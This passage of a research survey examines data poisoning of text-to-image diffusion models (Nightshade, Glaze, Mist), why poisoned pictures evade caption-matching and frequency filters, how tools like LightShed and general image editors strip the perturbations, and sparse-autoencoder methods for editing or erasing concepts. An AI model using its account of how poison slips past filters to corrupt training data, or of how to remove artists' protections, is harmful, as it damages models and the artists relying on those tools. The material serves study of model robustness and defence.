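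The structure mismatch fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.144 with mislabelled pictures and to 0.137 with perturbed ones, although according to the proof it should rise. Ding and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen destinations partly cancel each other's effects, and that poisoned pairs have fairly strong associations of their own. Contradictions between neighbours therefore contributed nothing to the measured rise in AD, which leaves the part of the theory that the four-concept example depends on with the least support.

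Another result is hard to explain if damage starts at the poisoned concepts and spreads. When 100 concepts were poisoned with perturbed pictures, they passed the CLIP test more often than the untouched concepts (81% against 72%). The poisoned nouns may have been easier to draw, but the pattern looks more like a general decline in quality.

The cross-attention maps fit the theory better. As the number of poisoned concepts grew, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon", which nobody had poisoned, became scattered noise. In prompts with two objects, the maps for the two words became nearly alike, so cross-attention no longer distinguished them. The failure therefore shows up in cross-attention, though a denoiser that had failed for some other reason might also produce such maps. Both words were more than 4.8 from every poisoned concept in CLIP's text space, so the team considered them unrelated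 to those concepts. In *Nightshade*, however, a single attack did measurable damage at distances of up to 9.0, so overlapping bleed-through from the poisoned concepts remains a possible explanation.

The same mislabelled data affected other generators very differently. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of usable pictures fell from 88% to 50% for SDXL and from 89% to 18% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which often produced a single block of colour. AD was identical in each case because it does not depend on the generator. Ding and colleagues suspect that the encoders or decoders of these two models handle unusual latents poorly. For models trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs, the usable share fell from 73% to 52% with 100 poisoned concepts, then levelled off at 47% with 250 and 48% with 500, although AD kept rising.

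Two smaller datasets help separate the effects of the amount of bad data and the number of concepts. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. When the team poisoned eight of them, about a third of the training pairs were false, yet the model still drew the other two classes correctly 87% of the time. A large share of false pairs is evidently not enough to cause collapse when there are few concepts to learn. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy on untouched classes fell from 74% to 57% with 50 poisoned classes and to 19% with 100. But the update covered only 100 classes, so in the last case it contained no correct pairs.

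Some findings went beyond those of *Nightshade*. A concept's frequency affects how easily an attacker can corrupt it, but frequency made little difference to collapse. Poisoning 500 less common nouns instead of the 500 most common gave almost the same AD (0.599 against 0.592) and left a similar share of usable pictures for other nouns (39% against 38%). The team also predicted that a collapsed model would be harder to repair than a clean one is to damage. This prediction was informal, since the formula for AD doesn't cover updates to a model that is already poisoned. After further training on 30,000 clean pairs, 73% of pictures passed the CLIP test, up from 57% but well below the original 90%.

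### Local damage and newer architectures

The theory explains general collapse better than bleed-through. Poisoning a single concept with 1% of the data can raise AD by only about 0.008, so Ding and colleagues infer that other concepts will be unaffected. When they tested five models poisoned this way, 12% of pictures of the poisoned concept passed the CLIP test, compared with 83% for 500 other concepts. But an average over 500 mostly distant nouns would hide damage to a few neighbouring concepts, which is where Shan and colleagues found it.

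A version with graded distances, as in the four-concept example, could explain this. It could also explain the damage from "fantasy art" to "dragon", since the two are probably close in the image graph. Nobody has proved a theorem for that version.

It is also unclear whether the theory applies to newer generators. Ding and colleagues tested only generators that use cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models process text and image tokens together and have no fixed text graph to match. AD depends only on training pairs and CLIP, so researchers can still calculate it for these models, but they can't use it to predict whether this design is more or less fragile.

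### Rival explanations

The idea that an overloaded model averages conflicting pictures is not what a well-trained model should do. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, show that a diffusion model trained to the optimum on mislabelled data reproduces the mixture in the data. If a fifth of the pictures captioned "dog" show cars, then

p(picture | "dog") = 0.8 · p(picture | dog) + 0.2 · p(picture | car)

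An optimal model would draw a dog four times in five and a car otherwise, but not a blend. Its noise estimate would average the two possibilities at the noisiest steps, then follow one as the picture becomes clear. Incoherent pictures therefore suggest that a collapsed model is far from this optimum. It may lack capacity, as the conjecture says, or it may have trained too briefly or unstably. SDXL is larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but did no better with 100 poisoned concepts, which counts somewhat against a simple lack of capacity. Na and colleagues also assume that a mislabelled picture is an ordinary example of what it shows, which isn't true of a perturbed picture.

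Scattered errors can be harmless. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 generators from scratch, with up to 20% of the labels or captions assigned at random. Error rates of up to 7.5% improved the quality and variety of the pictures, and only higher rates tended to reduce them. Ding and colleagues, however, saw heavy damage at 8%. The two studies used datasets of very different sizes, but they also used different kinds of error. Random swaps pair "dog" with a different wrong picture each time, while an attacker pairs it with the same wrong concept every time. The feature mismatch in AD counts both kinds of error equally.

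Collapse might also come from the weights moving too far from their original values, whatever the training data contain. *Unlearning* methods train a finished model to stop producing chosen concepts. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one recent method ruined a model after only 12 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds in the poisoning experiments. Adding penalties and constraints helped the model keep its other abilities, and the paper stresses limiting how far the weights drift. Ordinary updating can't be the whole cause, since the model that Ding and colleagues updated on clean data did not collapse, but poisoned pictures may cause larger errors and so larger changes to the weights. Repeating the poisoning experiment with a limit on drift would test this.

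The number of false associations doesn't seem to be decisive either. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can hold 500 of them and still generate good images from ordinary prompts if each association depends on a separate trigger word.

A simpler explanation is that related concepts share features inside the denoiser, such as a four-legged outline or fur. Changing what the model draws for "dog" would then directly change what it draws for "wolf". Hundreds of attacks would disturb most of the shared features, even if the model had not run out of capacity. This theory predicts both bleed-through and a gradual decline, but no one has tested it against the matching theory.

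Training two models on the same number of poisoned pictures could help show whether contradictions matter. One model's poison would map neighbouring animals to neighbouring vehicles, and the other's would map each animal to a random concept. The coordinated poison should do less harm to untouched concepts if contradictions between neighbours cause collapse, and about the same harm if the share of false pairs does.

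## Attempts to detect and remove the perturbations

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains poisoned pictures can discard them or clean them before training. Both approaches also provide evidence about the perturbations. If a filter misses a poisoned picture, the perturbation must have barely changed the features the filter uses. Protection that a routine image-processing step undoes must depend on fine detail that the step destroys.

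### Filters that look for a wrong meaning

Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade, with 300 poisoned pictures per concept. They assumed a developer who knows the Nightshade method and has the model the attacker used to design the pictures. Recall is the share of poisoned pictures that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned. Every filter in the table flags 10% of clean pictures.

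| Filter | Type of poison | Precision | Recall | Fall in attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption don't match | Mislabelled pictures | 91% | 89% | – |
| Picture and caption don't match | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | under 4% |
| High training error | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | under 5% |
| Unusual effect on the model's weights | Nightshade | – | under 32% | – |

The first two rows use an *alignment model*, a separate model such as CLIP that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Developers already use such scores to clean up scraped data. Filtering by these scores catches most cat pictures with dog captions, but only 141 of 300 Nightshade pictures. The other 159 are more than enough to poison SDXL, since 100 made it fail on the poisoned concept 85% of the time.

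Shan and colleagues explain the difference by how the two feature extractors learn. An alignment model learns to match pictures with captions, so it relies on high-level features such as which animal is present, whereas a generator's image encoder learns to reproduce pictures, so it has to keep fine detail. Nightshade optimises its perturbation against the generator's extractor, and the resulting change in fine detail barely affects the alignment model. Ding and colleagues' measurements of alignment difficulty fit this account. Perturbed pictures for 500 concepts badly damaged the generator but hardly changed the CLIP-based score.

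"Barely" may understate the perturbation's effect on the alignment score. A filter that flagged 10% of all pictures at random would catch only 10% of the poison, but this one caught 47%. Either the perturbation lowers the score noticeably, or many of the pictures already fitted their captions poorly, since Nightshade selects them by caption alone. Scoring the same pictures before and after the perturbation would settle this. Shan and colleagues also accept that a developer might build an alignment model more sensitive to the poison.

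The filters might be more effective in practice than this test suggests, because it used 300 poisoned pictures. At that number the attack is close to its maximum effect, so removing half of them weakens it only a little. If an attacker contributed only 100, the same filter would leave 53, which is probably fewer than Nightshade usually needs.

The precision figures, by contrast, overstate how precise the filter would be in practice. A precision of 63% with these error rates implies that about a quarter of the test pictures were poisoned. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poisoned ones, the filter would discard 10,000 clean pictures to catch 141 poisoned ones, a precision of about 1.4%. Even against mislabelled pictures, precision would be under 3%.

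Filtering out pictures with high training error has a similar drawback. Poisoned pictures are hard for a clean model to predict, but so are many ordinary web pictures, and some of these help a model learn to draw unusual things. The last filter in the table examined how each picture would change the model's weights and looked for outliers. Nightshade is effective because many of its pictures push the weights in similar directions, so looking for groups of pictures with similar effects might work better than looking for individual outliers.

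Developers could also watch for concepts that suddenly become more common. Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random 500,000-entry samples from LAION-5B. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. For more than 91% of the concepts attacked in LD-CC, adding 300 poisoned pictures changed the frequency by less than 30%. A 30% threshold would therefore miss most of these attacks and flag many concepts that had not been poisoned.

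Another defence is to discard all the captions and generate new ones with a model. Shan and colleagues tried this with BLIP, and attack success fell by less than 6%. Given a poisoned picture of a dog, BLIP usually still produced a caption about a dog or something related. If it had produced a caption about a cat, the caption would have matched the shifted latent, and the picture would have done little harm. Nightshade therefore withstands this defence only if the perturbation shifts the image encoder's latent without changing the captioning model's output to match.

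Further training on clean data doesn't quickly repair a poisoned model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

### A mismatch inside the autoencoder

In 2023, Cao and colleagues noticed that a Glazed picture changes more than an ordinary one when it passes through the autoencoder, which consists of the image encoder and decoder. They based a removal method called IMPRESS on this finding. It makes a further small change to the Glazed picture so that the autoencoder alters it less.

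The mismatch is good evidence that Glaze moves the latent, because a latent that partly describes another style should decode to something that differs from the input. But many different pictures can be encoded and decoded accurately, so accurate reconstruction doesn't mean that the latent has returned to its original position. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that Cao and colleagues only assume it will.

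In reply, the Glaze team ran IMPRESS using code from its developers. They objected that the original tests focused on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion can already imitate, so a mimic hardly needs the protected pictures. When the team used work by the living artists Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth surfaces in paintings by the historical artists Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, and it blurred unprotected pictures.

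They also criticised the use of CLIP to judge success. CLIP can still label a badly damaged cubist painting as cubist, although no mimic would be satisfied with it. They had stopped using this measure in October 2023.

These objections are reasonable, but there is little evidence for them. The reply shows sample pictures for four artists, without ratings from independent viewers, and the Glaze team had an interest in the result. A better test would include living artists as well as famous ones and have people judge the pictures.

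### Human raters judge the imitations

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, ran such a test on Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth (a tool meant to stop people from making fake personalised pictures), but not on Nightshade. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to imitate the artists. They compared ordinary training with four methods for weakening the protection, most of which processed the pictures before training with widely available tools.

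For each of ten prompts, raters saw one imitation based on protected art and one based on unprotected art. Five people judged which looked better, and a separate study collected five judgements of which came closer to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the imitation based on protected art. The protection makes no difference to the raters if the rate is 50%, and works very well if it is near 0%.

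The best single method reached a median above 40% against every tool. It did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS. When the team took the best of the four results for each prompt, the imitations beat those made from unprotected art. This comparison favors the mimic because the unprotected version had only one attempt, but a real mimic can also try several times and keep the best picture.

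Even when nobody tried to remove the perturbation, raters preferred the imitation from Glazed art 30% of the time if the mimic used an ordinary Hugging Face training program. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The Hugging Face program differed from the one in that evaluation mainly in software library, model and settings, and the perturbation was not designed around these differences. Shifting an image's latent is therefore not enough to protect a style, because the damage also depends on how the mimic trains.

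This helps explain why *Glaze* had reached a more optimistic conclusion. It tested noise, compression and tools that restore picture quality, and found that none of them defeated the protection. Hönig and colleagues' best method is a small variation on one of those tests. It uses a generative model to redraw fine detail, which replaces much of the perturbation with detail typical of ordinary pictures.

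Each artist's score for style or quality in the study rests on 50 judgements, so chance could move it by several points. The raters were not artists, and most artists the team approached did not want to take part. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay opinion still matters because buyers of art are often lay people. Protection also varied widely between artists. The removal methods did worst for artists whose style the model could hardly imitate even from unprotected pictures, so some of the apparent protection did not come from the tools.

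The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, and Hönig and colleagues write that it protects against the specific methods in their paper. They had found version 2.0 no better than the version they tested first. According to *GLEAN* (2024), which presents another removal method, the Glaze team reported that two of the earlier methods reduce picture quality because they destroy information. *GLEAN* claims promising results against version 2.1 after training on pictures protected with that version. The update can't help pictures that artists had already published with an older version.

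### A detector trained on the tools' own output

The filters in the Nightshade study looked for pictures whose meaning seemed wrong. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for traces left by the tool that altered the picture. Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, run them on ordinary pictures and compare each picture before and after. *LightShed* used these pairs to train a network that estimates the perturbation in pictures it was not trained on.

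LightShed's estimate of the perturbation should be almost blank for a clean picture, but it contains a pattern for a protected one. LightShed flags the picture if that pattern is varied enough, and can then subtract the estimate to clean it. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the perturbation looks different in each image, "but it's still the same process that is applied".

LightShed's best-known result is a true positive rate of 99.98%, meaning that it flagged that share of the Nightshade pictures in the test. It also correctly passed 100% of the clean ones. The project's website calls the 99.98% "accuracy". Both figures measure detection, not removal of the perturbation, although the team reports that removal was effective too.

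A detector that made no mistakes on 10,000 clean pictures could still have a false positive rate of 0.03%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 180,000 pictures in a dataset of 600 million, which most developers could easily accept.

The contrast with the alignment filter's 47% shows that the perturbation has a consistent structure that a trained network can recognise, even though it is faint to people and mostly irrelevant to a model that matches pictures with captions. Some regularity is hard to avoid because Nightshade uses the same optimiser to solve the same kind of problem for every picture, against similar image encoders.

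A detector of this kind learns from examples, so although *LightShed* reports that a single network can recognise pictures from several protection tools, a tool that works very differently might require retraining. Developers of protection tools could also keep their programs private, but artists would then have to send their work to a server. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, and describes the project as a way to work with other scientists on better protection.

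### Do poisoned pictures resemble their anchors?

According to the Nightshade paper, a poisoned picture of a dog has features close to those of its anchor image, a cat. Martin and colleagues seem to contradict this, concluding that the perturbations change the features in a structured way without giving the picture a different meaning.

One test ran LightShed, without retraining, on 36 images: nine pictures in different artistic styles, each in a clean version and in versions protected with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. In a t-SNE plot of features from one of LightShed's middle layers, the images grouped by content, with all four versions of each picture together. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions formed separate small clusters, while the Glaze version overlapped with the version that had both protections.

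This doesn't refute the claim about anchors, because Martin and colleagues examined a different feature space. Nightshade shifts an image's features in a generator's image encoder, and its design doesn't require the same shift in LightShed's features. The alignment filter already showed that two extractors can respond very differently to the same perturbation. The content groups suggest that LightShed retains a good deal of information about the scene, even though it is designed to estimate perturbations.

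The plot also has no anchor images in it. Suppose the clean dog is at 0 on a line, its anchor is at 10 and the poisoned dog is at 4. The poisoned dog is still closer to the clean dog than to the cat, and it would probably join the dog's group in a plot with eight unrelated scenes. Yet it has moved 40% of the way to the cat, which might be enough to mislead a model in training. A direct test would compare two distances in the generator's encoder:

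‖E(x + δ) − E(a)‖ ÷ ‖E(x) − E(a)‖

Here x is the clean picture, δ the perturbation, a the anchor and E the image encoder. A value near 1 would mean the perturbation had hardly brought the picture closer to its anchor, and a value near 0 would mean the picture had reached the anchor. Measuring this for a few hundred pictures and several encoders would provide much more information about Nightshade than a t-SNE plot.

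Martin and colleagues also examined individual layers of LightShed. Protected pictures produced stronger responses than clean ones, mostly in the second and third layers and in a few channels, with little response in the fourth and fifth layers. This is consistent with LightShed detecting a texture rather than a wrong object, although the network was trained to find such textures.

They report that LightShed detected 93.8% of Nightshade pictures, 50% of Glaze pictures and 100% of those with both. A rate of 93.8% is impossible with nine pictures per tool, since eight out of nine is 88.9%. The figures fit the same study's 288 artificial test pictures, which combine one base image with six types of noise, six masks and eight strengths. That gives 48 pictures for each type of noise, and 45 out of 48 is 93.8%. The rates apparently describe noise taken from Glaze or Nightshade and partly masked,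 often at low strength, so they don't show that half of all Glazed artworks escape detection.

LightShed never detected one kind of coarse random noise in the artificial pictures, which Martin and colleagues attribute to its absence from LightShed's training. A detector that recognises the traces of known tools can therefore miss other kinds of change. But this noise doesn't protect images, so it is still unknown whether a perturbation can mislead a generator without leaving such traces.

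Martin and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations follow a picture's content, but this test provides less support than it seems to. They blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measured how much the result differed from the protected picture. The difference inside the black patch is the protected picture's own brightness, while the difference elsewhere is only the faint perturbation. The resulting map therefore mostly shows where the picture is bright, whichever tool protected it. This probably explains why the maps for Glaze and Nightshade look so similar, and why the team found that lighting dominated the maps on smooth objects. The team's frequency measurements are better evidence that the perturbations follow the picture's structure, because they compare the clean and protected versions directly.

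### General image editors as removal tools

LightShed requires collecting examples and training a network. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, asked whether general image models could do the same job with a short written instruction. They tested six protection schemes, including watermarks and tools against face manipulation. Their style-imitation tests used Mist, not Glaze or Nightshade.

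In one test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings, either as they were or after cleaning. INSIGHT is an earlier method designed to remove this kind of protection, and FLUX was the general model. The scores measure how often CLIP recognised Van Gogh's style in the generated pictures.

| Training pictures | Van Gogh was CLIP's first choice | Van Gogh was among the top three |
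|---|---|---|
| Protected with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| Redrawn by FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% |

The general model clearly did better than the specialised one. How much of the style returned is less clear, because 4.1% is a low score for a first choice and the comparison doesn't include unprotected paintings. The scores also come from CLIP, which the Glaze team had rejected for this purpose. The redrawn paintings were much less similar to the originals than the protected ones were, scoring 0.43 against 0.81 on SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical.

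For a second test, Pleimling and colleagues used photographs of cats and asked people to compare the pictures that a trained model generated. In over 80% of comparisons, the raters judged pictures based on GPT-4o's redrawn cats more fitting than pictures based on clean photographs. Since the redrawn cats led to better results than the originals, GPT-4o can't simply have restored the photographs; it replaced them with cleaner, more typical cats. That suits someone who wants a model to draw cats, but an artist's style may consist of the unusual details that a model like GPT-4o smooths away.

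The same raters preferred pictures based on clean photographs to those based on LightShed's output in over 85% of comparisons, and the team concludes that LightShed fails to remove Mist. But the raters showed no significant preference between clean photographs and Mist-protected ones. If Mist did little harm in this test, the poor results with LightShed may come from damage LightShed caused. The test was also small, with 15 raters and 100 picture pairs split between five conditions, so a real effect of Mist could have gone unnoticed. An unfair set-up is unlikely to explain the result, because the two papers share an author, Murtuza Jadliwala, and the LightShed team supplied the trained network.

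Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build perturbations that would survive redrawing. While computing the protection for UnGANable, a face-protection tool, they repeatedly passed the picture through the redrawing model so that the optimiser could account for the redrawing. Only about 17% of the 17 pictures kept their protection. A similar attempt with SIREN, which lets owners trace the use of their pictures, also failed. These are only two tools, but the defender had the large advantage of knowing which model would be used, which real artists don't know. The team suggests putting perturbations into broad, gradual changes across a picture, which redrawing tends to preserve. Such changes are probably harder to hide from viewers.

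Larger and newer models were generally better at removal. Against UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 3 succeeded on 78% of pictures and SDXL on 64%. Because a perturbation stays the same after an artist publishes the picture, it becomes easier to remove as models improve.

### Raised costs or false security

Hönig and colleagues think this disadvantage is inherent. The artist has to act first, and the mimic can wait for a better method or try several. Critics of Fawkes made the same argument about cloaked photographs of faces. Even if an artist replaces an old picture with a better-protected copy, the earlier version may survive in an archive. Artists also can't check how well a tool protects their own style, and may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) likewise refers to "a false sense of protection". Foerster says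 in a University of Cambridge statement that artists need to know they are still at risk.

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way to make unauthorised scraping less attractive, and any defence against it has to work on millions or billions of pictures. They also argue that detection would not defeat its purpose, because if a developer finds the poisoned pictures and leaves them out, the perturbation has worked as a "do-not-train" notice that the developer can't ignore.

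The argument that removal takes too much computing time depends on how many images someone needs. A mimic who copies one artist needs only a few dozen, so even a slow removal method is practical. Glaze protects against this kind of mimic, so making removal slower offers little security once an effective method is public.

Someone who trains a general model needs more processor time to redraw the pictures. If redrawing one picture takes a second on a graphics processor, redrawing 600 million would take about 167,000 processor hours, slightly more than the 150,000 that Shan and colleagues cite for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. If a detector like LightShed needed a hundredth of a second per picture, it could check the whole dataset in under 1,700 hours, and the developer could then redraw or discard only the pictures it flagged. Both processing times are assumptions, but detection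 only has to be much faster than redrawing to save most of the extra processor time.

If a developer discards the flagged pictures, an artist who objects to AI training gets what she wanted, but the pictures can no longer damage the model. Cleaning the pictures and training on them defeats both aims. Discarding is simpler and carries less risk of leftover poison, so a developer with plenty of other data has good reason to prefer it. A mimic who wants one particular style can't discard the pictures and will try to clean them.

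The law might deter people from removing the perturbations, even if removal software improves. In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues point to Section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to protected works. They suggest that applying Glaze probably counts as an explicit refusal to allow training, but leave open whether Section 1201 covers attempts to remove Glaze's perturbations.

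## Changing concepts inside the model to test the map

Two concepts can be close together on a concept-embedding map even if the generator draws them differently. A text encoder might place "dog" near "leash" because the words often appear in the same captions, while the denoiser uses different features to draw fur and leather. Changing one concept inside the model is a more direct test of whether the denoiser uses the same features for another. If changing how the model draws dogs doesn't affect how it draws wolves, the distance between "dog" and "wolf" on the map reflects something other than shared features.

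Poisoning is one way to intervene on a model, but it changes many weights at once and gives the experimenter little control over which ones. Researchers can also change a single feature while the model generates an image, or edit the weights to remove one concept. Neither method is perfectly precise. If an edit to "dog" also damages "wolf", the two concepts might share features, or the edit might just have been imprecise, so a good experiment also checks concepts that shouldn't change.

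### How a sparse autoencoder works

The denoiser's activations are hard to interpret because a single value can reflect several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few reusable features.

1. **Record activations.** They generate many pictures and save the activation vector h at each position in the grid, at a chosen layer.
2. **Learn the features.** They train the autoencoder so that h ≈ Wz + b. Each column of W is a feature, each entry of z gives the amount of one feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖h − (Wz + b)‖². To keep z sparse, the autoencoder usually keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.
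3. **Interpret a feature.** They look at the pictures, and the regions within them, where the feature is most active.
4. **Change it.** While the generator draws a new picture, they replace h with h + a·wᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's column in W. A positive a turns the feature up, and a = −zᵢ switches it off.
5. **Compare the images.** They generate the picture with and without the change, starting from the same random noise, so that any difference comes from the feature.

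An invented example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose h has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "fur" = (1, 0), "metal" = (0, 1) and "stripes" = (0.6, 0.8). The vector h = (3, 4) could be three units of fur plus four of metal, or five units of stripes. With k = 1, the autoencoder uses stripes. If it had never learned a stripes feature, it would have needed both fur and metal to represent the same activation. The features therefore depend on both the autoencoder and the generator.

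### Switching features on and off in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They chose four of the 11 blocks in which the prompt steers the picture, and recorded the change each block made to its input. Generating pictures for 1.5 million prompts gave them 384 million vectors per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, of which 160 could be active at each position.

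To test whether the features control the picture, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as "a cute little pig" and "a cute little bunny". They generated both pictures from the same noise and used a segmentation program to outline the two animals. They then regenerated one picture while subtracting some of its animal's features and adding some of the other's. LPIPS measured how much the picture changed, and CLIP measured how well it matched the other prompt. A precise edit should improve the match without changing much else.

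The team checked 450 pairs of prompts by hand and dropped those that the model drew or the program outlined incorrectly, which left 296 pairs covering nine kinds of edit. For a given amount of change, the learned features gave a better fit than individual neurons in every category except deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture. They also did better than copying the whole activation, although that simple method was highly effective. The main advantage of the features is finer control, because the experimenter can transfer a few at a time.

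The blocks also had different roles, so a map based on one layer could miss connections that exist in another. Features from one block mattered most for adding, removing or changing objects, and features from another for colour, material, background and style. A third block seemed to control composition when the team experimented by hand, but few of its features were selected in the benchmark. That may be because the paired prompts usually called for similar compositions.

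These features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL, without further training. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts, notes that the same approach suits models that take many steps, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, if researchers record activations at several of those steps.

### Removing styles and objects with SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used sparse autoencoders to stop a model from drawing chosen concepts. They tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, which comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them. They trained one autoencoder for styles and one for objects, each on a different block and each with 20,480 features. To find the features that belong to a concept c, they scored every feature i at each denoising step:

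score(i) = mᵢ(with c) / Σⱼ mⱼ(with c) − mᵢ(without c) / Σⱼ mⱼ(without c)

Here mᵢ is the feature's average activation on pictures with or without the concept. Dividing by the total over all features keeps features that are active everywhere from dominating the ranking. A high score means the feature is much more prominent when the concept is present.

Very few features scored highly. The method used one feature per style at each step, and an average of 1.9 per object. The table compares the results with those of three methods that change the generator's weights. SalUn retrains a selected part of the weights, ESD retrains the denoiser, and UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly. "Removed" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the target, and "kept" is the share in which it still recognised the other concepts.

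| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

This model seems to represent styles almost separately from other content. Changing one feature removed a style and left nearly everything else unchanged. Objects were harder to isolate, and removing an object made the classifier fail to recognise the style in almost a quarter of pictures.

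But SAeUron multiplies a feature's activation by a negative number wherever the feature is more active than average, which pushes the picture away from the concept rather than just switching the feature off. The strength setting was −1 for every style, but for objects it ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. A setting of −30 could damage a picture even if the feature had little to do with cats. The scores for other objects suggest that the effect was still fairly specific, but a test of the map would need to show whether removing cats mainly harmed pictures of dogs, and an average over 19 objects doesn't show that.

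The benchmark also makes concepts easier to separate. Its developers had fine-tuned the generator on these styles and objects, and Cywiński and Deja built their 81,600 training prompts from the same lists. In a general model, styles overlap and often have no agreed name, so there may not be one distinct feature for each.

### From the U-Net to diffusion transformers

Most of this evidence comes from the U-Net, but Surkov and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on one layer of FLUX Schnell, a fast transformer model. The autoencoder's features changed the pictures in recognisable ways, though the team showed only examples.

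*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers in more detail. It starts from the premise that interpreting a feature doesn't prove that the feature can be used to control the picture. A feature might be active wherever there is a dog's ear without helping to draw the ear. The method summarises the image regions that activate a feature as a point in a space shared by images and text. A user describes the desired change in words, and the program looks for features whose points match the description. It then adds a matching feature to the model's activations and measures the effect inside and outside a chosen region.

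They compared two ways of searching, direct and contrastive. Contrastive search found features that brought the chosen region closer to the description, as measured by the image-text model SigLIP 2, but it didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture better. They also tried several strengths for each case and counted the best result, so a user who had to pick a strength in advance would probably get weaker results. Features in transformers can therefore change the picture as intended, but this is weaker evidence than SAeUron's results for styles that the model has clean, separate parts.

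### How far to trust a feature and its label

The choice of training pictures affects which concepts the autoencoder can isolate. Cywiński and Deja tested this by training an autoencoder on only 25 of the 50 styles. It removed those styles 99.8% of the time but removed the other 25 only 51.0% of the time, and removing an unseen style did more harm to other styles. The generator was the same and could draw all 50, so the difference came from the autoencoder. A generator may therefore still represent a concept even if an auditor finds no feature for it.

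One concept can also be spread over several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticizes SAeUron for this and proposes training the autoencoder with concept labels to tie each concept to fewer features. That should make removal simpler, but it gives up the original method's ability to find features nobody thought to label.

A clearly labelled feature may not be the only place where the model holds information about an object. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to identify the object in a picture from feature activations. It worked well with the one or two features they had selected for each object, but it also did notably better than guessing with the same number of randomly chosen features, so features that nobody would have labelled with the object's name also held some information about it.

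The labels are interpretations by people or by other models. Cywiński and Deja gave GPT-4o five pictures at a time, with copies that highlighted where a feature was active, and asked for a one-sentence description. For the features used to remove rabbits, it described faces and eyes for one set of pictures and faces and ears for another. Both descriptions are plausible, but all the pictures showed rabbits, so this step couldn't show whether the same feature also responded to the faces of cats. The selection score makes that less likely because it penalises features that are active on other concepts. A stricter check would be to predict from the label which new pictures activate the feature, including pictures without rabbits.

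Research on language models has found similar limits. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that learned features are not guaranteed to be complete. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a gap between how interpretable a feature is and how useful it is for controlling the model. These findings may not apply exactly to image generators, but they agree with the caution in *D-Scope*.

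### Writing a concept as a mixture of words

Instead of learning new features and then naming them, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, started with words. Their method, Conceptor, represents a concept as a weighted mixture of entries from the text encoder's token table:

w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ, with every α ≥ 0

For each concept, they had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures. They then trained a small network to weight each of the roughly 50,000 tokens so that a prompt with the weighted mixture would help the denoiser reconstruct those pictures. A second term in the training objective favoured mixtures that depended on only a few tokens, and the final mixture kept the top 50 tokens.

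The team tested 188 concepts, from professions to phrases such as "impression of Japanese serenity". Pictures made from the mixtures were closer to the originals than those from six other methods. Over the whole set, FID was 9.8 for Conceptor and 18.2 for the next-best method, which searches for an ordinary prompt to reproduce the pictures.

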